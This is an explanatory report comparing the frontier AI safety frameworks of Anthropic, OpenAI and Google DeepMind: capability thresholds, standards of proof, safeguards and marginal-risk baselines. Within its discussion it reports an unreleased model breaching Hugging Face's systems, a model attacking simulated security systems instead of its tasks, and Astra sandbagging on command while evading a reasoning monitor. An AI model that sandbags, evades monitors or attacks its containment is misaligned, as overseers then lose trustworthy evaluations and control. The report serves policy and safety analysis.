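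The participants fit Anthropic's policy, which gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic technical background. Going from three stages to eight also looks like significant help. But the threshold concerns people who can both make and deploy a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The test stopped at production, two stages short, and the stand-in might correspond to a weapon that could kill dozens of people or to one that could kill millions. Anthropic could reasonably decide either way.

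The decision might change little in practice. Anthropic already has the protections the threshold requires, including filters that block dangerous biology requests, with exemptions for trusted users. It promises to maintain or improve these protections. The likely outcome is a general release with those filters.

OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, so the graduates also qualify under its definition. But OpenAI compares the model's help with a different baseline, which is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A search engine in 2026 may give AI-written answers. If so, the comparison group had more help than OpenAI's baseline allows, and the difference measured against that baseline could be larger than five stages.

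It is less clear whether a model "enables" a novice to create a threat if it helps them complete eight stages out of ten. On a strict reading it does not, because nobody finished, but a looser reading would count it because someone who gets that far could find the rest elsewhere. OpenAI says it has treated thresholds as crossed when it could not rule that out, which suggests a High rating. It could then release the model once it judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough.

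Google DeepMind classifies people who might misuse a model by their resources rather than their training. A graduate working alone would have few resources and would probably fall within the group its critical level covers. It is harder to judge whether the institute's results reach that level, because the level depends on additional expected harm compared with a world without generative AI, and the institute measured completed stages.

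To get from stages to harm, Google DeepMind would have to estimate numbers that the test does not provide. Suppose 200 people with this training attempt an attack each year, and the model raises each one's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. The model would then add

200 × (0.0001 − 0.00001) = 0.018

successful attacks a year. If an attack kills 1,000 people, that is 18 expected deaths a year. If it kills 100,000, the figure is 1,800. An assumption about the weapon has changed the answer a hundredfold, which could be enough to move the model from the tracked level to the critical one.

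Under Google DeepMind's framework, a model below both levels automatically counts as an acceptable risk. At the tracked level, the company would have to assess the residual risk, and at the critical level it would also need a safety case. But the model could pass either review and get the same filtered general release as under the other two frameworks. For this finding, the frameworks differ more in the reasoning they require than in the release they are likely to produce.

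The developers' decisions would differ more if the model were more capable. Suppose it is connected to laboratory robots and carries out all ten stages without human help, and the product is a known pathogen that governments regulate. That meets OpenAI's Critical level, which covers the full production cycle of a regulated threat, so OpenAI would have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's higher threshold covers only novel weapons, so a known pathogen would stay in the lower category and, under its stated plan, Anthropic would rely on the filters and security it already uses. Google DeepMind has only one critical level for biology, so it would prepare a safety case and recommend security level 2+.

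If the model instead helps a team of recent PhDs with millions of dollars design a new pathogen, OpenAI would again have to halt. Anthropic would extend its existing protections to more uses. It isn't clear that any Google DeepMind threshold applies, because a team with that much money might not count as having low to medium resources. The company could still decide that the model crossed the threshold by helping groups with less money, but it would need separate evidence for that.

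### Cyberattack and the meaning of a halt

All three frameworks cover biology, but Anthropic's has no cyberattack threshold and gives no specific reason for the omission. Anthropic says it wants to concentrate on its highest-priority catastrophic risks, and it may think most cyberattacks, even very costly ones, fall below that level.

OpenAI considers a model's hacking ability a danger to its own safeguards as well as to outsiders, because a model that can break into computer systems might also get past the sandboxes and monitoring that OpenAI uses to control it. OpenAI therefore requires safeguards against misalignment before a model rated High in cybersecurity is used on a large scale inside the company. Misalignment is the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

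Google DeepMind is less concerned about theft of the weights. It acknowledges that governments might want to steal a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks, but it expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the damage. It concludes that security above level 2+ would probably sacrifice too much innovation. Its recommendation for cyberattack therefore includes a judgment about benefits, made before anyone has tested a particular model.

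The British institute's main finding from the spring was that a model could take over an undefended company network by itself, which is hard to place in either framework. OpenAI's High level refers to "reasonably hardened targets", and a network with no security staff may not be one. A model can also reach High by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws, so OpenAI didn't need to decide whether such a network counts before giving GPT-5.5 the rating. Google DeepMind would have to estimate how much extra harm attackers could do with such a model, which the institute did not measure.

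Mythos Preview's attacks on real software, including the Linux kernel, put it at least close to OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI might have had to stop developing a model like that, while Anthropic's framework did not require Anthropic to restrict access to it.

Four months later, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its own model Astra had reached the Critical level, according to the company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements but allowed other work to continue.

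OpenAI had also stopped some training because another of its unreleased models had, in a separate incident, breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models OpenAI intended to release. On 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

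OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and announced that the model's safeguards had reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) dates the release to 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI made Astra broadly available but initially reserved the model's most advanced cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

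OpenAI's rule to "halt further development" is weaker than those words suggest, and someone who read them in 2025 would probably have expected a longer and more complete stop. Development can resume once OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, which OpenAI writes itself. The framework did not yet contain that standard, so the company worked out many of the requirements while parts of the project continued. The rule still had some effect, since OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release and says the stricter security slowed its research at great cost.

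The Critical rating also took some interpretation, because its threshold refers to exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The expert-led tests that OpenAI described covered one hardened browser and one hardened operating system, and Astra broke into both using previously unknown flaws. Under this wording, a company that wanted to avoid the rating could have argued that two systems are not many, but OpenAI chose the more cautious reading.

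### AI research: how fast is too fast?

The thresholds for AI research contain more numbers than those for biology and cyberattack, so they are easier to compare. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have before. In the company's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. At twice that rate, one year would bring two years' gains, or 9² = 81 times.

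OpenAI's Critical level is much further away. One of its two tests is whether a model can produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time the same progress took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is the step from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain, a year at five times that rate brings a gain of 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold.

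A model that doubled the pace of progress could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold but remain well below OpenAI's speed test. It would probably also reach Google DeepMind's acceleration level, which requires only that progress be "substantially accelerating from historical rates". OpenAI could rate the model Critical under its other test if it worked as a superhuman research scientist. Otherwise, OpenAI would require only the stronger security that comes with a High rating. Anthropic would have to publish a risk report with outside review, and Google DeepMind would prepare a safety case and recommend security level 3.

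The companies' thresholds also differ on cost. Anthropic's covers a model that could replace its entire research staff at up to five times the human cost, while Google DeepMind's requires "approximately comparable" costs. A model that could do all the work at four times the human cost would cross Anthropic's threshold but probably not Google DeepMind's. Google DeepMind's wording is also ambiguous about how much work the model must take over, because "any team of researchers" could mean a single team or every team.

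Anthropic's threshold uses numbers, but the company acknowledges that it "has proven difficult to operationalize" and revised it in April and again in July. Under the July revision, a model does not cross the threshold if AI does a great deal of the research but overall progress stays level because something else, such as a shortage of computing power, is slowing it down. Anthropic wants to detect progress that feeds on itself, and a steady trend gives little reason to expect that. But this means a model could make research several times faster than it would otherwise have been and still not cross the threshold.

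### What the frameworks have in common

Despite these differences, the frameworks share a basic design. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, compares the policies of twelve developers, including Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon. The first element it lists is capability thresholds, which the Frontier Model Forum also found in most frameworks.

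Google DeepMind also counts testing throughout a model's life, and outside advice where appropriate, among the core components of such frameworks. The companies have borrowed from one another. OpenAI credits Meta's framework with helping to shape its criteria for deciding which dangers to track, and it based its capabilities and safeguards reports partly on Anthropic's.

Because of this common design, an outsider can expect all three companies to test whether a new model can help with biological weapons, and to strengthen its protections if the danger looks serious. It is much harder to predict whether a company will decide that a given result crosses a threshold, or that its protections are then good enough. METR's list contains some older versions, such as Anthropic's policy from before the February rewrite, so frameworks that matched when METR compared them may no longer match.

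Outside readers have criticised how much the companies leave to their own judgment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, praises the clearer structure but objects that the safeguards sections don't state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. On that view, the framework "isn't much of a commitment". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April update, calls it an improvement overall but finds that the company still relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability. It also calls the new governance section thin. That section is three sentences long and doesn't name the person or committee that accepts a risk.

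Anthropic and OpenAI are more specific about who decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision together. At OpenAI, an internal safety group recommends safeguards, company leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the process. Outsiders therefore know who decides at these two companies, but still have to guess what those people will consider "significant" help or a "sufficiently" small risk.

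## How much evidence and which safeguards are enough

A framework can describe a dangerous ability precisely without specifying how sure the company must be that a model has it. Tests are noisy and rarely reproduce the actual danger, so some doubt always remains. One developer acts when it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, while another waits for positive evidence that it has. After adding safeguards, a developer must also decide how much evidence it needs that they work.

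### One score, two verdicts

Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on radar, deals with this kind of decision. A radar operator who waits for a clear blip will raise fewer false alarms than one who reports every faint blip, but will miss more aircraft.

Suppose an institute has one test of dangerous ability. Harmless models score around 0 and dangerous ones around 2. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so the groups overlap. Alder, the more cautious of the two invented developers, treats any model that scores above 0.5 as dangerous. Birch wants stronger evidence of danger, so it sets its cut-off at 1.5. The last two rows of the table assume 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous.

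| | Alder (cut-off 0.5) | Birch (cut-off 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of dangerous models caught | 93% | 69% |
| Share of harmless models flagged | 31% | 7% |
| Dangerous models missed, out of 10 | 0.7 | 3.1 |
| Harmless models flagged, out of 90 | 28 | 6 |

A model that scores 1.0 counts as dangerous for Alder and harmless for Birch, though neither has misread the test. To see how sure each developer needs to be, compare how likely a score *x* is for a dangerous model and for a harmless one. With these curves, the ratio is

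e^(−(*x* − 2)²/2) ÷ e^(−*x*²/2) = e^(2*x* − 2).

At a score of 1.0 the ratio is 1, so the score is equally likely from either group. If one model in ten is dangerous, the chance that this one is dangerous stays at 10%. The ratio is 0.37 at Alder's cut-off, which lowers the chance to about 4%, and 2.72 at Birch's, which raises it to about 23%. Alder therefore acts when the chance of danger is above about 4%, and Birch when it is above about 23%.

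These percentages imply that Alder and Birch disagree about how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to restrict a harmless one. To minimise its expected losses, a developer should restrict a model when the chance that it is dangerous, times the loss from missing the danger, exceeds the chance that it is harmless, times the loss from a false alarm. Alder's cut-off therefore makes sense if a miss is about 24 times as bad as a false alarm, and Birch's makes sense if it is about 3 times as bad.

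Better testing can reduce the disagreement even if neither developer changes its mind about how bad each kind of mistake would be. If the institute averages four independent tests, it halves the standard deviation. The best cut-offs then move to 0.875 and 1.125, and the share of models that score between them falls from 24% to 3%.

But averaging removes only random error. If the testers fail to bring out the full ability of dangerous models, those models might score around 1 on the original test instead of 2. Alder's original cut-off would then catch 69% of them and Birch's only 31%.

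### Which standard the companies use

Before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it could deploy a model with the lower of two sets of safeguards only if it had evidence that the model's abilities were below the policy's thresholds and "sufficiently far away" from them. In May 2025, Anthropic applied the stricter set to Claude Opus 4 without concluding that the model needed it, because it could not clearly rule out that need.

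Ruling out danger became harder as models improved. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for AI research, but that being confident of this was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to explain how it was controlling the risks from a model with misaligned goals. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, so that it would not have to rely only on its judgment that the model was below the threshold.

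Anthropic's current policy mixes the two standards. It counts the AI research threshold as met "if we determine" that models could replace the company's research staff or that progress has accelerated dramatically, which seems to require positive evidence. But for the acceleration, Anthropic only has to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress and find it plausible that automation is a substantial cause. Google DeepMind also allows for doubt by setting alert thresholds that prompt a closer look before it concludes that a model has reached a critical level.

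OpenAI applied both standards to a single model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting for the High level in biology, with pass marks based on human experts' scores. Astra passed three of them, and OpenAI concluded that the model should be "precautionarily treated as High", though studies in real laboratories might later change that.

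One of Astra's three passes depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. On 60 questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below the pass mark of 80%, but it had declined to answer many of them fully. When OpenAI counted all of those refusals as correct, the score rose to 90%. This method gives the highest score the model could have earned, so it suits a company trying to rule out danger.

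To check whether Astra reached the Critical level in biology, OpenAI ran four tests of skills related to biological design. Astra missed the pass mark on all four, even in a version trained not to refuse, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. Astra came closest at predicting which engineered virus shells would package properly, scoring 0.528 against a pass mark of 0.600. OpenAI used a survey of 14 outside experts to help set the other three pass marks, and acknowledges that choosing the marks was difficult.

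These failures are some evidence that the model isn't dangerous. OpenAI points out that one of the tasks is more constrained than designing something new, so a model that does badly on it may well be unable to design something new. But OpenAI also describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what a model can do. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra before release, found that Astra was the first model to generate designable proteins within the time and computing limits of one of SecureBio's tasks. A developer that had to rule out the Critical level would probably have wanted more tests.

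OpenAI may have asked for stronger evidence because wrongly rating a model Critical would burden the company more than wrongly rating it High. A High rating in biology mostly means keeping filters the company already has, while a Critical rating requires stronger safeguards both during development and before release. But failing to identify a Critical model would also do more harm than failing to identify a High one, and OpenAI took the cautious approach to cyberattack risks at the Critical level.

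| Source | Threshold | Wording | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, policy before February 2026 | Any capability threshold | Abilities must be "sufficiently far away" | Stricter safeguards |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | AI research | "if we determine"; "observe or expect" | Anthropic decides |
| OpenAI, 7 August 2026 | Critical, cyberattack | "cannot rule out" | Stricter safeguards |
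| OpenAI, Astra system card | High, biology | "precautionarily treated as High" | Stricter safeguards |
| OpenAI, Astra system card | Critical, biology | No test result "above the Critical threshold" | No further safeguards |

Ruling out danger also depends on the model performing as well as it can on tests. OpenAI tested whether Astra could sandbag, meaning deliberately do worse on a test than it could. Astra's score on questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 85% to 69% when OpenAI told it to sandbag. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate wrong answers. The same monitor caught nearly all of the deliberate wrong answers from the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol.

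Astra did this because it was told to, so this is not evidence that it held back in the biology tests. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect covert sandbagging, so a low score is now weaker evidence of safety than it was for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Does a test settle only the facts?

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists make value judgments in the course of doing science, not only when they advise on how to use the results. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses. Because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, the scientist has to decide when it is strong enough, and this depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, people should demand more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. The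 same reasoning suggests that testers make value judgments when they establish the facts, even if someone else decides what to do about them.

The score of 1.0 fits Rudner's argument well. An institute that had to report whether the model was dangerous would need a cut-off. By choosing one, it would take a position on how bad a missed danger is compared with a false alarm, even if it never mentioned the consequences of either.

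Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let others act on that. The same hypothesis may matter to many decisions, and a mistake about it can do more harm in some than in others. Wrongly concluding that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus is worse if the vaccine is for children than if it is for animals, and the scientist who tests the batch may not know which it is for.

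Rudner had anticipated this argument. He argued that someone who reports a probability of 10% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 10%, and must have decided that the evidence for it was good enough. Jeffrey answered that being 10% confident of something is different from accepting a statement about its probability.

Jeffrey's advice works for part of the problem. The institute can publish the score of 1.0 and the two curves, and Alder and Birch can each apply their own cut-off. Britain's AI Security Institute did something similar when it reported that Mythos Preview had completed the simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts and let others decide whether that was too many.

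But Rudner's worry still applies to the choices testers make before they have a number to report. They decide how long a model may work on a task, how many attempts it gets and whether a refusal counts as a correct answer. Astra scored either 63% or 90%, depending on whether refusals counted as correct. Testers can make these choices without accepting a hypothesis about danger, but each choice makes one kind of mistake more likely and another less likely.

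The US National Research Council dealt with the same difficulty in *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), a study of how agencies regulate hazards such as toxic chemicals. It separated risk assessment, which estimates the harm from a hazard, from risk management, which weighs the possible responses against economic, social and political concerns. The council wanted agencies to keep the two distinct, without moving assessment into a separate organisation, so that officials' preferred policy would not shape the estimate.

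The council also accepted that an assessment involves choices that science cannot settle. Scientists may know only how a chemical affects rats at very high doses, and several defensible methods of estimating the risk to people at low doses can give very different results. The council recommended that agencies write guidelines for such choices in advance and apply them consistently. OpenAI's treatment of refusals works like one of these guidelines, because the company had used the same rule in earlier system cards.

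A test can show that a model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts under stated conditions. Concluding from this that the model is "not Critical" also requires the company to decide whether it is worse to underestimate or overestimate the risk. Testers can't remove every value judgment from their work, but if they publish the scoring rules and the uncertainty along with the result, readers can see where the judgments are and apply their own.

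### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to release

OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how a developer's decision can change along with its standard of proof. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that it could not rule out the Critical level of cyberattack capability. *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the OpenAI safety researcher Boaz Barak as saying he was proud that the company was "erring on the side of caution".

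The finding was preliminary. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explained that OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical. Muncaster's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (2026) missed this distinction at first, reporting that the company had assessed the model's abilities as "critical" before quoting the weaker wording a few lines later.

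The possibility that Astra was Critical was enough for OpenAI to introduce stricter controls. It isolated its test environments, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the protection of its weights. It also paused projects that did not meet these controls, and a significant number were still on hold on 18 August, when the company was still saying that Astra "may" be Critical.

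OpenAI applied the same cautious rule to individual alarms from its new monitoring system. According to OpenAI, when the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

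By 1 September, OpenAI had evidence that Astra could exploit hardened software. When a hardened browser opened a file that Astra had prepared, the model escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer itself. On a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. GPT-5.5 had fallen short in a similar test in the spring. OpenAI had previously written that it could not rule out the Critical level, but it now wrote that it believed Astra met it.

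Two days later, OpenAI released Astra with its strongest cyber abilities restricted. It planned to give more defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI therefore had stronger evidence of danger when it released the model than when it had paused work. This makes sense only if the safeguards had improved enough in the meantime, so the decision depended on how much proof OpenAI required that they worked.

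### When safeguards count as sufficient

The cautious assumption is that safeguards fail until the developer shows they work. A company can be cautious in judging a model's capabilities and still accept modest evidence that its safeguards work. OpenAI's test for release is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Critics had already objected that its framework doesn't state how sure the company must be.

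Astra's results on misuse were mixed but clearly better than the previous model's. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a nearly 60% chance of succeeding at least once.

That figure covers only the model's own refusals, but OpenAI also uses filters and investigates suspicious accounts. If the filters stopped 90% of what the model let through, an attacker would have about an 8% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and about a 57% chance in a hundred, unless OpenAI closed the account first. Whether safeguards like these are enough depends on the refusal rate, how many attempts an attacker can make, and how much harm one success allows.

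OpenAI also had to guard against the model taking harmful actions that nobody had asked for. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra very hard hacking tasks in a simulation where they could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of tests and Astra in none. On 9 September, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that a lack of failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings. Even in the same setting, 100 tests without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

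Other results made the protections look weaker. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and Astra had more control over that reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When the AI Security Institute told both models to follow a constraint on how they reasoned, Astra complied in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%. The institute found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether it would succeed in doing so. The institute had limited time and could not complete its tests of the model working as an agent.

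OpenAI disclosed on the day of release that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when told to. It also presented evidence that Astra was less inclined to misbehave than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, including about half as many serious warnings in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. It was reasonable to conclude that Astra was safer in these respects. But OpenAI probably would not have released the model in September if it had applied its August standard to the safeguards and waited until it could rule out a serious failure.

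Filters and monitors have their own cut-offs, and OpenAI accepted many false alarms when it set Astra's. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users might have to review a flagged action, while API tasks would stop. OpenAI expected more of these interruptions at launch than it ultimately wanted.

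Anthropic proposes a different standard for safeguards on models that could help people with basic training produce known biological or chemical weapons. It recommends that every developer of such models make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument would probably have to show that jailbreaks cannot reliably bypass the safeguards for long. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but does not guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting. Its own plan also requires its filters to be at least as robust as the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers, which it built to block requests for help with such weapons.

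A minimum standard based on an older product is easier to check than a strong argument, but it may be too low for a more capable model. For example, a filter that lets through one harmful request in a thousand might be good enough for a model that can only give a rough outline of a weapon, but far too weak for one that can produce a working design.

### Anthropic's pause in November

Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion about some of its own safeguards in the autumn. In an essay of 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests, were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). *Anthropic is pausing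 the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reported the pause.

Johnson's article combines this decision with a separate one. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the six-week delay in Johnson's headline applied to pretraining, the first main stage of building a model. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and no security incident had prompted the delay. Amodei also disclosed that the company had limited its own staff's use of another model while it strengthened its monitoring. Only the pause in general release depended on the misuse filters, and it was to last until they improved.

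In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the danger of misuse depends on a developer's safeguards "and how they test them". This view is consistent with holding back a model because of its filters, whatever its capability scores. It also fits Anthropic's explanation in the spring that missing safeguards were a reason not to offer Mythos Preview to the public.

In September, OpenAI decided that its protections were good enough for Astra, a model it had rated Critical. In the autumn, Anthropic decided that its own protections were not good enough for its newest models. Anthropic may have required stronger evidence, its unreleased models may have been more dangerous than Astra, or its filters may have been weaker than OpenAI's. Outsiders can't tell these explanations apart, because Amodei's statement about the pause names no models and gives no test results for the filters,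 and the two decisions have no test in common.

A useful comparison would have the same attackers test both companies' filters, with the same time and number of attempts. It would also need a shared test of what the models could do once an attack succeeded. OpenAI is working with other companies on a common rating system for jailbreaks, which could help them agree on how serious a particular jailbreak is. Each company would still have to decide how many serious jailbreaks it could tolerate before holding a model back.

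## Whether risk is measured in itself or against rivals

After a company estimates how well its safeguards work, it has to choose what to compare the remaining risk with. The risk may look much smaller if the company leaves out harm that attackers could do anyway with similar tools.

### Residual and marginal risk

Safety engineers traditionally compare inherent risk, the level before any safeguards, with residual risk, the level that remains after them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) observes that AI developers increasingly rely on marginal risk, the difference in risk relative to a chosen baseline. Marginal risk is *H*₁ − *H*₀, where *H*₁ is the expected harm in a year when the developer releases its model and *H*₀ is the expected harm in the baseline.

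Suppose that a share *s* of the harm would happen anyway because some attackers would do the same damage with another tool. The marginal risk is then (1 − *s*) times the residual risk. In the earlier example, Alder counted all of its $50 million residual risk, which was far over its limit. If it had assumed, as Birch did, that four-fifths of the harm would happen anyway, its figure would have been 0.2 × $50 million = $10 million, just within the limit. Alder could then have released the model without improving its filters or raising its limit.

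How large an increase in risk looks also depends on how a developer expresses it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. If heart attacks killed 100,000 people a year and sharks killed 10, a 5% rise would mean 5,000 more deaths a year from heart attacks and one more every two years from sharks.

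Marginal risk makes most sense for dangers that existed before AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates how often an attack would happen without language models, using historical rates, past cases and expert advice, and then estimates how much the models add. This doesn't work the same way for the risk of humans losing control of an AI system, because without the AI there is no such risk to subtract.

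### The choice of baseline

Developers have used several baselines. Amazon's framework compares a model with publicly available research and existing tools such as internet search. Microsoft's also includes AI models whose weights anyone can download. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists four other possible baselines: human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model.

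The earlier biology example shows how much the choice matters. Graduates using the new model completed eight stages of a ten-stage protocol, while those with a search engine completed three. Suppose the institute adds four more comparison groups, and the developer has decided that a gain of two stages or more is unacceptable without stronger safeguards.

| Baseline | Stages completed | Gain from the new model | Verdict |
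|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates with a search engine | 3 | 5 | Unacceptable |
| Graduates with the best AI models of 2023 | 4 | 4 | Unacceptable |
| Graduates with the developer's previous model | 6 | 2 | Unacceptable |
| Graduates with a rival's current model | 7 | 1 | Acceptable |
| Experts without AI | 9 | −1 | Acceptable |

The new model's result is eight stages in every row. The first row shows how AI has changed the danger, and the fourth shows what this release would add if attackers can already use the rival's model. The last row helps a developer judge whether a model can replace a scarce specialist, but a model that falls short of an expert can still be a great help to a beginner.

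*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* divides baselines into those without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, and those that include the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers' policies are inconsistent about which kind they use. One reason is that a company can use different baselines at different steps. OpenAI measures how much a model helps with biology against a baseline of 2021 tools, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to the best models of 2023. But both companies also have rules that take rivals' current models into account in deciding which safeguards to require. A model can therefore cross a threshold on the older baseline and still get weaker safeguards because of the newer one.

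Ziosi and colleagues list the lack of a shared baseline as an open problem in the field. They classify it as a shortcoming in implementation rather than a lack of scientific consensus, which suggests that developers could make their results easier to compare without waiting for better science. For example, developers could publish the gain over a fixed early baseline alongside the gain over current models.

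### Rules that depend on what rivals do

By October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors. OpenAI's is the most detailed. If another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires for that kind of danger.

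The framework allows the change only if OpenAI rigorously confirms what the rival has done and concludes that the change would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". OpenAI must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that the provision drew criticism when OpenAI introduced it. In 2026, OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

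Google DeepMind added a broader condition in February 2025, when it wrote that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It removed that line in September 2025, but the new version still allowed the company to adjust its recommended security levels if a model was not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. The reasoning is clearest for theft, since a thief gains little from stealing one company's weights if an equally capable model is easier to steal or free to download.

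In February 2025, Meta built the comparison with rivals into the definition of its top risk level. A model reaches that level only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies have equivalent models, neither model reaches the level, because an attacker could use either one. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

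### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 it widened the exception so that it might lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small", and it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

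But this was an exception to a firm general rule. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's measures kept the risks "below acceptable levels". According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, the company had originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

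Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that rule. Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on what every developer does, so a careful company that paused alone could make the world less safe, because it would lose its ability to do safety research and the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The policy therefore now separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry.

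Anthropic still accepts some duties regardless of what other developers do. It must maintain its existing protections against known biological and chemical weapons and publish a report every three to six months on the risks that remain after its safeguards. It must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models.

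If Anthropic thinks the industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also publish what it knows about rivals' capabilities and safeguards, how the comparison affected its decision, any benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the risk report along with the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer.

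In two situations, Anthropic firmly promises to delay a model that crosses its threshold for AI research until the company meets the required standard. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

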